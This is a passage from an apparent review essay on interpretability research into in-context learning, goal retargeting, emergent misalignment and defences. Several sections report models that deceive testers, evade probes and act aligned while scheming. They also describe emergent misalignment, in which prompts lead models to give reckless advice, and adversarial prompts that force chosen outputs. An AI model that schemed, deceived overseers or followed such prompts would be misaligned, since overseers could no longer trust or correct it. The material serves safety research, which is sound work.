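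Wentworth answered that a general search process could produce suitable heuristics for each new goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance between any two points, which is a useful guide for the search. This heuristic depends on the maze but not on the destination. He also argued that human minds must contain a search that others can redirect, because people solve unfamiliar problems at work all the time.

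Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can give its search a new goal, but the search is fast because it uses heuristics that estimate who will win. To maximise the number of pawns, it would need new heuristics, and probably a new round of learning to find them. A retargeted system might therefore lose to rivals that still pursued their original objectives. One reply was that a retargeted system needn't be as efficient as its rivals if people can retarget all the systems that matter.

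The two sides came closest to agreeing when they discussed recursive search, in which one search starts others. For example, a system writing a report may search for a plan, then for a way to carry out each part. Wentworth wants to retarget only the outermost search, so that the inner ones still work towards whatever plan it produces. The commenter who favoured heuristics agreed that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

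The game experiments give each side some support. The Sokoban network's weights extend routes in much the same way wherever the targets are, as Wentworth's general search would. But other weights start those routes at targets and stop them there, so the goal is built into several parts of the algorithm. Even if someone retargeted Leela's look-ahead, later layers that favour other moves could still override the result.

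### Has anyone changed a goal?

The closest attempt is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which studies a network that finds cheese in a maze and identifies eleven channels that track where the cheese is. When the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding square, although some squares were harder to steer it towards. When they subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference that cheese makes to the activations, the agent ignored the cheese.

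These edits redirected the agent, but they may have changed its information rather than its goal. An agent that goes to an empty square because its activations indicate cheese there is still looking for cheese. The cheese vector also suggests that the goal was unchanged, because it worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. A vector that removed the agent's interest in cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

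A third edit is harder to classify. The agent was also drawn to the top-right corner, and adding a "top-right vector" strengthened this tendency. The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, in which case the edit changed the balance between two goals. But they made the vector by comparing a maze that had a path to the corner with the same maze without one, so adding it may only have made the network represent the corner as reachable.

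*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tested Wentworth's idea directly. Its attempts to edit the agent's goals failed, but copying weights worked. The researcher fine-tuned versions of the agent on other objectives, then copied between 500 and 50,000 of their 5 million weights into the original, which then performed as well as the fine-tuned versions. The change can therefore be fairly small, but someone has to train an agent on the new objective first, and retargeting was supposed to make that unnecessary.

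*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* suggests a stricter test, in which researchers train an agent to collect red keys and blue keys, then edit it, without further training, so that it collects purple ones. None of the experiments described here has passed a test like this. Function vectors don't pass it either, because they only switch a language model between tasks it can already do.

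### Writing the objective into a layer

Engineers can avoid the problem of finding a hidden objective by building the optimiser themselves. The mesa layer, which von Oswald and colleagues built to check their account of transformers, fits a linear rule $\Phi$ to the context by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert v_i - \Phi k_i \rVert^2, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \quad v_i = W_V x_i,$$

plus a penalty that keeps $\Phi$ small. The keys and values come from learned matrices, as in an ordinary attention head. Nobody has to probe this layer to find out whether it optimises or which kind of error it reduces, because both are in the code.

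The formula doesn't reveal what the layer predicts, though. Suppose each example in the context contains a question, represented by one number, along with an accurate answer and the answer that the user would like to hear:

| Example | Question | Accurate answer | Welcome answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In this example, the key is the question. If training sets $W_V$ to select the accurate answer, the layer learns to multiply by 2 and answers question 3 with 6. If training sets $W_V$ to select the welcome answer, the layer learns to multiply by 3 and answers 9. Both layers minimise the same written objective and fit their examples perfectly, but the first learns to give accurate answers and the second learns to give flattering ones.

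In this example, the difference is visible in $W_V$. In a language model, earlier layers compute $x_i$, a vector with thousands of entries, and nobody knows in advance what the entries represent. To find out what $W_V$ selects, researchers need the same probes and interventions they would use on a hidden optimiser. The rest of the network is also still learned, so it could contain another optimiser or override the explicit layer's answer.

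An explicit layer does make it easier to monitor how much each example affects the answer. Suppose the layer that predicts accurate answers receives a third example, planted by an attacker, that pairs question 1 with the answer 12. Ignoring the penalty, the least-squares rule becomes $(2 + 8 + 12)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 22/6$, or about 3.7, and the answer to question 3 rises from 6 to 11. Because the layer solves a known problem, a monitor can repeat the calculation without the planted example and find that the example moved the answer by exactly 5. The monitor could do this for every example and flag any with an unusually large effect. But a large effect wouldn't show whether an example was malicious or just informative, and the monitor would measure only the effect on this layer's output.

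### Deception, and whether other methods could do the job sooner

Most of these routes depend on much better interpretability than exists today. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues for developing it urgently, mainly because a deceptive model may behave well whenever people test it. He compares testing a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. He wants developers to be able to give a model a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and to repeat the scan after trying to correct the problem.

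As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. A deceptive objective that arose in training might also be harder to recognise than a planted flaw.

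Finding a planner might not be the right way to catch a deceptive model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on all three Sokoban studies, had hoped to use interpretability to detect scheming, in which a system acts to advance goals of its own. On the podcast AXRP (2025), he acknowledged that this might not work, because a model needs very little reasoning to get from having a goal to concluding that it should appear aligned for now. It could do this as a quick reaction, without a long plan like those in Sokoban for researchers to find.

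Simpler tools have problems too. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, reports that linear probes detect false statements with reasonable accuracy but have difficulty when the deception is sophisticated or when training has taught the model to evade them. Developers could instead read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which requires no access to its activations. But Naseem also cites evidence that models' explanations of their own answers can be superficial or misleading.

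A commenter on Wentworth's post preferred methods that still work when interpretability is poor, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A debater could point out that its opponent's activations suggest the opponent is thinking about making a pathogen, even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Retargeting a search would be impossible with such limited tools. The Sokoban results support the commenter. Bush and colleagues used probes of 160 numbers each to read the network's plans and redirect the agent before anyone had explained how the network made those plans.

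The case for simpler methods is therefore stronger against complete reverse-engineering than against interpretability as a whole, since debate and monitoring can both use partial results. Amodei's point about behaviour also still stands, because testing outputs cannot distinguish two models that give the same outputs in every test. But if his forecasts are right, developers will need safeguards besides interpretability for several years. In 2025 he was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most of them by 2027, but he also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

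## Has this research explained or prevented any unsafe behaviour?

So far, research on how in-context learning works has explained a few failures in very small or older models and contributed to at least one defence for larger ones. It has helped less with the most worrying recent failure, in which harmful examples make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers found the main trigger and a fix for this by varying prompts, but they tried to find the mechanism and could not.

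### Harmful examples that affect unrelated answers

Emergent misalignment is when a model picks up one narrow bad habit and then misbehaves much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts. Afonin and colleagues later showed that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They explained it as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

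Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, objected that "context" covers several different things. A prompt can present the same text as an example of how to answer, a document to consult, the model's own earlier reply or the output of a software tool. They took eight pieces of reckless financial advice, presented them in different ways, and put 64 other questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They repeated the experiment with new sets of advice, ten in all, and did the same with advice on extreme sports.

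Gemini gave misaligned answers in about 31 per cent of its financial-advice runs and 32 per cent of its sports runs when the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers. When the same advice appeared as documents, the rates were below 1 per cent. The difference was almost as large on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical risk, health or crime. For example, when asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if it had seen the examples, but suggested learning a few basic phrases if it had seen the documents. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and human raters who didn't know which prompt produced each answer found similar rates.

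Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation further, using one set of financial advice:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples of an assistant's answers | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

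The question-and-answer format was therefore harmless by itself. The misaligned answers depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. The request to continue was not enough to cause them either, since it produced none when the team replaced the reckless advice with sensible advice of the same length.

These results make the conflict account more precise, because the harmful text was always in the context but the model usually followed it only when the prompt presented it as a pattern. They don't show what happens inside the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same results, since a model that obeys a request to continue reckless advice will give reckless advice.

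The effect also varies between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 continued harmful answers when they appeared in its own earlier turns, but almost never when they appeared in tool output. Gemini continued them in both cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, but the team collected only 32 answers per condition from each, too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. Long runs of examples can weaken safety training, but Gemini's emergent misalignment was strongest with two to eight financial examples. It fell with longer contexts, which led Gemini to refuse more often.

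### The search for a mechanism

Research on function vectors suggests an obvious hypothesis. The examples might create an internal representation of something like "give reckless advice", which then affects the answer to any question. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this on gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model whose activations outsiders can inspect. They measured how the request to continue changed the activations halfway through the network when the advice was harmful, and subtracted the change it made when the advice was safe:

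$$(h_{\text{harmful, continue}} - h_{\text{harmful, neutral}}) - (h_{\text{safe, continue}} - h_{\text{safe, neutral}})$$

The resulting vector picked out the dangerous combination of harmful advice and a request to continue, both on new financial prompts and on sports prompts, which the team had not used to find it. If the model used this representation to produce its answers, misalignment should have fallen when the team subtracted the vector and risen when they added it.

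Subtracting the vector did not reliably reduce misalignment, and adding it did not reliably increase it. Without intervention, 20.3 per cent of answers to the financial prompts were misaligned. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 12.5 per cent at two strengths. At the highest strength the rate fell only to 18.8 per cent, and random vectors gave between 6 and 22 per cent. Adding the vector gave 9.4 per cent, below the starting rate. Liu and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about the vector. Like a successful probe, it shows only that the information is present.

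Liu and colleagues' fix came from their experiments on prompts. They added a system message telling Gemini to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence, and left the user's message unchanged. In each of four tests, misaligned answers fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to none out of 105. In a separate check on usefulness, the model still retrieved a code from the untrusted text every time. A developer could adopt this fix without knowing anything about attention heads. Liu and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence, and don't present it as a general protection.

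*Conditional misalignment* studied the form of the problem that fine-tuning causes, along with fixes such as mixing harmless data into the training set or adding harmless training afterwards. After these fixes, models could pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a question contained cues from the harmful training data. A system message might also suppress the behaviour only for prompts like those in the test. Knowing the mechanism could help most by showing whether a fix had removed the tendency or only hidden it.

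There is some evidence that internal measurements can predict how far the fine-tuned form will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared prompts with the harmful training data, using the activations each produced in the model before fine-tuning. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less likely it was to elicit misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning. A developer could use this to choose which prompts to test first. But the method relies on measuring similarity and doesn't require an explanation of in-context learning.

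### Heads that copy false labels

Mechanistic research revealed more about a simpler failure, in which models copy errors from their prompts. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models prompts in which every example had the wrong label. The errors were consistent, so if one vegetable was labelled "sport", all of them were. Behavioural tests had already shown that such prompts reduce accuracy. In tasks with more than two labels, the models increasingly chose the false label that the examples suggested, which showed that they were copying the error instead of guessing at random.

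Halawi and colleagues tested whether the models reached the correct answer and then replaced it. They used the logit lens, a method nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, which shows what a model would predict if its computation stopped at a given layer. In GPT-J, predictions were about equally accurate with correct and false examples until roughly layer 14 of 28. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this drop "overthinking" because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped early.

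They suspected the attention heads in the later layers, and tested this by setting the output of all those heads to zero. The table gives average accuracy over 14 classification tasks.

| Model | False labels | False labels, late heads removed | Correct labels | Correct labels, late heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
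| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Removing the late heads helped GPT-J considerably and GPT-2 XL a little, but it didn't help GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three.

To find the heads responsible in GPT-J, the team looked for a variant of the induction head that matches by category. When the query is "beet", such a head attends to the labels of earlier vegetables and makes those labels more likely. They gave each head a score:

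$$\text{score} = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{L-1}$$

$A_{\text{same}}$ is the attention on labels of examples from the query's own category, $A_{\text{other}}$ is the attention on all other labels, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that placed 60 per cent of its attention on the vegetables' labels and 20 per cent on the rest would score $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$.

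The researchers chose the five highest-scoring heads, about 1 per cent of the total, using only a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 other tasks, with little loss of accuracy on the correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were false, removing the chosen heads narrowed the gap by about 15 per cent on average, but widened it on some datasets.

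Knowing the mechanism helped in this case. A test of outputs couldn't have shown that GPT-J was closer to the right answer halfway through its computation than at the end, or that a few heads found on one toy task would affect many other tasks. Knowing the mechanism also led to a partial fix, though only in a laboratory, and it left more than half the gap.

### Is a false label always a mistake?

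A head that copies labels does so whether or not the user wants them copied. Swapped labels may be errors, but they may also define a new task, which is why other researchers use them to test whether a model can learn from its context at all. The check on correct examples could easily miss the loss of much of a model's ability to learn new rules. With correct labels, the model can often recognise the task from training, so its accuracy might not fall.

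*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) provides more direct evidence of the drawback. Ye and colleagues gave models sums with answers that were always one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and asked for 3 + 3. A model that follows the examples answers 7. Google's Gemma-2, with 9 billion weights, did so 86 per cent of the time after 16 examples. Using activation patching, the researchers found that some attention heads record the mismatch between the expected answer and the one in the example. Six later heads retrieve this information and apply it to the new sum, and each contributes part of the "+1" rule.

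When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of those six heads with their output on normal sums, Gemma-2 answered every question with ordinary addition instead of the altered rule. This would be a perfect repair if the examples were mistakes. But they found the same mechanism in base-8 addition, a legitimate task in which 5 + 3 is written as 10, so permanently disabling the heads would probably damage useful learning too. These may not be the same kind of heads as those Halawi and colleagues removed from GPT-J, but developers face the same difficulty with both.

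Yin and Steinhardt's ablations caused a similar loss of few-shot accuracy, and removing only a few heads can do serious damage. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing more than three induction heads effectively stopped a model from detecting the patterns in its tests. The loss also depends on the model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that induction heads mattered more in models enlarged during training or built to reuse layers than in an ordinary transformer.

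Removing only the most obvious heads may also leave much of the behaviour intact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five known induction heads in GPT-2 accounted for only 60.8 per cent of its ability to copy from a repeated random sequence. A larger group of heads, identified from the weights, accounted for virtually all of it. Most of the additional heads did almost nothing when removed one at a time, so a search that tests heads individually would miss them. A developer would have to remove more heads to stop the copying completely, which would probably do more damage to ordinary performance.

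Removing components has apparently worked better for some other problems. Naseem describes work that identified the attention heads and feedforward blocks responsible for toxic text and reduced harmful outputs with little effect on harmless abilities. People rarely want a chatbot to produce toxic text, but they constantly want it to follow patterns in their prompts.

Later researchers have used Halawi and colleagues' work on intermediate predictions more than their repair of removing attention heads. Belrose and colleagues developed a more accurate version of the logit lens and drew on the overthinking result to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text a model will read. Halawi and colleagues' preliminary analysis had found that these prompts also produced overthinking. The advantage of a detector over removing heads is that it can leave in-context learning alone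 and raise an alarm only when the intermediate predictions look suspicious.

### How robust is the learned algorithm?

In the simplest transformers, researchers can sometimes predict a failure from the algorithm itself. Take the earlier regression example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 predicts 3. If someone changes the first label from 2 to $y$, the prediction becomes

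$$0.1 \times (3y + 24) = 0.3y + 2.4.$$

Setting $y$ to 92 makes the prediction 30, and other labels can produce any other number. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* proves that this also works on trained one-layer linear transformers. An adversary can make the network output any number by changing only the label or only the input of any one example in the prompt. This works because the network has learned a gradient step, which has no way to filter out an outlier.

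Exact least squares, the textbook algorithm, is no safer. It predicts $3(y+8)/5$ in the example, so a label of $y=42$ is enough to make it predict 30. Statisticians have robust methods that limit the influence of outliers, but training didn't favour them in these networks because the training data contained no outliers. This is a success for mechanistic understanding, since knowing the algorithm lets us explain the weakness, calculate exactly how to exploit it and see what a more robust algorithm would need.

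The team also trained larger, standard transformers in the style of GPT-2 on regression problems with 20 input numbers and 40 examples. Prompts derived from the gradient-step formula made these networks less accurate but couldn't force a chosen answer. When the team searched for a harmful prompt using the network's own gradients, changing the input of one example was enough to force one. Changing a single label usually wasn't, so the learned algorithm was more robust than least squares in that respect. Still, the team concluded that the transformers probably have other weaknesses that least squares lacks.

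The team also trained larger networks with the same design and data from different random starting weights, and a prompt that controlled one often failed to control another. The same prompts usually worked on several of the smaller networks, which had three or six layers. This result doesn't show whether the larger networks learned different algorithms or different versions of one algorithm. Either way, someone who had found one model's weakness couldn't assume that the next version would share it.

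Adding layers did not consistently reduce the problem. Giving the network more examples helped when the adversary could change a fixed number of them, but not when the adversary could change a fixed proportion.

Adversarial training, in which the network trains on prompts designed to mislead it, did help. Adding 100,000 steps of it after 500,000 ordinary steps worked about as well as using misleading prompts from the start. Networks that trained against changes to three examples also became much more resistant to changes to seven. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly when the training used altered inputs and moderately when it used altered labels. Adversarial training didn't depend on knowing the algorithm either. It requires only a way of finding inputs that make the network fail, and engineers already used it on image classifiers.

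### A defence derived from the theory

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used the mathematics of these small networks to improve a defence for language models. Standard adversarial training takes a lot of computation because finding a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards means searching through an enormous number of possible texts. Continuous adversarial training takes less because it makes small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens (their embeddings) instead of changing the words. It worked in practice, but nobody had explained why training on altered vectors should protect a model against altered text.

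Fu and Wang studied the question in a one-layer linear transformer that performs regression in context, with an added matrix that converts inputs into embeddings. The network trains to minimise its worst error when an adversary may change the embedding of each example by up to a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{y}_\theta(\text{context} + \delta) - y\right)^2\right]$$

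They proved an upper limit on the trained network's error when an adversary changes the original inputs. The limit falls as $\epsilon$ grows, which would explain why the less computationally demanding method works. It also depends on the embedding matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks inputs in different directions. The limit is lower when these values are neither very large nor very small.

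A simple case suggests why. If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the matrix stretches one direction tenfold, an adversary who changes the input by 1 in that direction changes the embedding by 10, far more than the changes made during training. If the matrix shrinks another direction tenfold, a useful difference of 1 between two inputs in that direction becomes 0.1, which the training changes can easily obscure.

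Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values when training real language models. They tested it on six models against six common attacks and report a better balance between robustness and ordinary usefulness than continuous adversarial training achieved without the penalty. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier defence that also drew on this theory. The paper's proof concerns transformers that become robust after training on contexts with only a few altered examples, much like the networks that were trained against three changes and resisted seven.

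Here, a theory of in-context learning led directly to a new defence, and researchers would have been unlikely to choose that penalty by looking only at a model's outputs. But the proof is about linear regression in one layer, and nobody has shown that a language model resists harmful prompts for the same reason. The penalty might instead work by making training more stable, for example. Fu and Wang also didn't need to find an optimiser, an objective or a particular attention head inside any of the six models. They used the theory to decide what to change, but needed ordinary tests of the models' behaviour to find out whether the change worked.

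## What capability gains has this research produced?

Research on in-context learning has contributed to several new network layers. Some match transformers in small language models or process long texts with less computation, but there is little sign that any has made a leading model more capable. Related layers have probably reached large released models, but they use a learning rule that is older than the interpretability findings.

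A claimed gain should be attributed to this research only if the designers credited the research, the design would have been hard to reach without it, and the advantage persists in much larger models. Credit is the easiest to check because papers usually cite their influences. Necessity is harder to check because nobody can know what would have happened without a particular paper, but an earlier design that works in nearly the same way is good evidence that the paper wasn't needed.

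### From induction heads to H3

Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each position with every earlier one. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead carries a summary of the text, called a state, and updates it at each token:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so the computation grows almost in proportion to length. These models still predicted text less well than transformers did when Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

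The researchers used two small tasks. In the induction task, a marker appears twice in a random sequence, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs at once. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the right answer is 2. The table compares these results with each design's perplexity on web text, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

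| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

The task scores come from two-layer models and the perplexities from 12-layer models with about 125 million weights. Gated State Spaces and S4D were existing state space models. Fu and colleagues concluded from their failures that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

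$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are queries, keys and values, as in an attention head, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The inner state space model can delay each key by one position, so when the layer reaches the 2 in the example, the delayed key comes from the letter "a". The layer multiplies this key by the value for 2, and the outer state space model carries the product forward. When "a" appears again, the layer multiplies the stored product by the query for "a", which retrieves the value for 2.

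The delay does the same job as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. It also resembles a change Olsson and colleagues made to attention. They mixed each key with the one before it, which gave one-layer transformers the in-context learning they had lacked. The design is therefore linked to the interpretability findings by its structure as well as by a citation.

H3 came much closer to the transformer on ordinary text than the older state space models did. Results on the two tasks didn't perfectly predict results on text, though. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but did worse on text.

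Fu and colleagues then replaced two of the H3 layers with ordinary attention, and this hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer's 20.6. The largest hybrid they trained had 2.7 billion weights. On the Pile, a large collection of text, it reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it averaged 56.8 per cent without examples and 55.5 with three, while the best transformer of that size averaged 55.5 and 53.0. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

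Another of the team's results counts against crediting all of this to induction heads. The team also added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which had done barely better than guessing on the induction task, and its perplexity fell from 24.0 to 19.8. That is only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid and still better than the transformer. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from combining attention with some kind of state space model, and much less from the features that the recall tasks inspired. Part of the speed also came from a faster algorithm that the team wrote for training state space models on modern chips. The algorithm works for any such model and does not draw on research on circuits.

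### Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and made more systematic use of the small tasks. A Hyena layer alternates two operations:

$$z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t \,(h^n * z^n)_t$$

The convolution $h^n * z^n$ is a weighted sum over earlier positions, with weights that depend on how far back each position is. The layer multiplies the result by $x^n_t$, a quantity computed from the current token, so what passes through depends on the text. A Hyena layer with two rounds of these steps and suitable weights is an H3 layer.

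To choose a method for producing the convolution weights, which may cover many thousands of positions, the team trained two-layer models on associative recall using several methods. They made the task harder by lengthening the sequences and adding more possible tokens. Generating the weights with a small network worked best, and the gap widened as the task became harder. They used this method in Hyena, which recalled the right item 97.2 per cent of the time at a length of about 131,000 tokens, compared with 0.6 per cent for H3.

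Poli and colleagues also tested designs on counting, arithmetic, finding the most common token, and learning a function from examples. They report that the designs ranked in the same order on these tasks as on the Pile. This is perhaps the more important result for capabilities, because training a two-layer model on an artificial task takes far less time than training a language model. If the small test is reliable, engineers can use it to reject many bad designs quickly.

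A Hyena model with 355 million weights came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, using about 18 per cent fewer arithmetic operations in training. Hyena layers ran twice as fast as an optimised version of attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Below about 4,000 tokens they were no faster, because they use the chips less efficiently. All the language models in these experiments had fewer than a billion weights.

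### What H3 and Hyena owed to interpretability

Both teams credited interpretability research. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve variants of their two tasks accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Poli and colleagues describe their tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and cite the same work. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two designs, quotes a stronger acknowledgement from the Hyena team, that their work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers. That sentence isn't in the acknowledgements of their April 2023 draft, but the draft's introduction makes the influence clear.

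It is more doubtful that the research on induction heads was necessary for H3. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall task from a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues on fast weights, a kind of short-term memory for neural networks. They took the multiplications in H3 from linear attention, which also predates the research on induction heads. Someone who had never heard of an induction head could have tried the 2016 task on a state space model, seen the model fail and looked for a remedy.

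Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to think that the task mattered for language. Their claim may have been too strong, since Yin and Steinhardt later found that few-shot tasks in larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads. But engineers could benefit from the claim even if it was only partly right. Text often repeats names and phrases, so a model that can't look up what followed an earlier occurrence will predict text badly, whichever heads matter most for few-shot prompting.

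Neither design has clearly proven effective at large scale. In reply to the forum post, Lawrence Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that, as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or "persisted with scaling". He attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, the observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake methods with more built-in structure. The post had also predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

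Later comparisons fit Chan's reply for the original layers. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) compared its design with six efficient alternatives to attention, but not with H3 or Hyena. One of the six was Mamba2, by Tri Dao and Albert Gu. Dao was also one of H3's two lead authors, so some of H3's influence may have survived in Mamba2.

The small tests from this research may have stayed in use longer than the layers. Von Oswald and colleagues judged MesaNet partly by how well it recalled information from its context, using benchmarks that Simran Arora and colleagues had assembled. Arora co-wrote related work with Michael Poli and Christopher Ré, who both worked on Hyena. Recall tests could have improved many later designs without appearing in any of them, so their contribution is very hard to measure.

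### From a learned optimiser to the mesa layer

The mesa layer came more directly from interpretability research. Von Oswald and colleagues built this new architecture partly to test their account of transformers, so they presented both in the same paper.

With keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and a query $q$, the layer returns

$$\hat y = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top + \Lambda\Big)^{-1} q,$$

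where $\Lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the fitted rule small. In the earlier regression example, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3. Without the penalty, the layer gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2}{1^2 + 2^2} \times 3 = \frac{10}{5} \times 3 = 6.$$

A real mesa layer always has some penalty, which pulls the answer towards zero. With $\Lambda = 0.5$ it would be about 5.45.

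This first version was impractical for large models. It updated its solution one token at a time, but the chips used for training work best when they process many tokens at once. With about 400 million weights, it took roughly ten times as long to train as the later version. It also had no working way to forget old text, which made its perplexity about 23 per cent worse.

In MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues removed both obstacles. The network keeps two running totals, one for each bracket in the formula. $G$ sums the products of values and keys, and $H$ sums the products of the keys with themselves. Before adding a new token's products, the network multiplies both totals by a number between 0 and 1, so that older tokens count for less.

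It then computes $(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q$ by the conjugate gradient method, which solves a set of equations by repeatedly improving an estimate, without inverting the matrix. Multiplying the result by $G$ gives the layer's output. In the example, the solver turns the query from 3 into 3/5, and multiplying by 10 gives 6. The team had proposed the same two stages for deep transformers, preparation followed by a single gradient step.

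The method became practical because each step of the solver has the same form as linear attention, for which engineers had already written fast code. One of those engineers, Songlin Yang, co-authored MesaNet. The interpretability research gave researchers the idea of what to compute, but didn't help them compute it quickly.

### How well MesaNet performed

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. They gave every design the same surrounding network and the same data in the same order, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. These controls make the comparison more informative than most, because developers of new layers often tune their own design more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

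With 1 billion weights, MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 across six text datasets. This was about the same as the transformer's and lower than that of any of the earlier recurrent designs, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The closest of these, Gated DeltaNet, had a perplexity of 13.87. Solving the least-squares problem almost exactly therefore reduced perplexity by only about 0.6 per cent compared with taking one gradient step per token.

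Average perplexity also combines results from early and late in a text, where the designs differed. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer for roughly the first 500 tokens and worse later on, when there was more context to use. The table gives results for the 1-billion-weight models on tests that depend more on that context.

| Test | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
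| Reasoning that needs long context | 43.9% | 44.8% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Recalling information from the context | 40.5% | 39.5% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words, 100 examples | 7.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

MesaNet did better than the transformer at unscrambling words but worse at translating from 50 examples. It was more than ten percentage points behind on recall, because attention can return to any earlier token, while a mesa layer has to compress the whole text into two matrices of fixed size. A least-squares rule is the best linear summary of the context, but it still loses detail.

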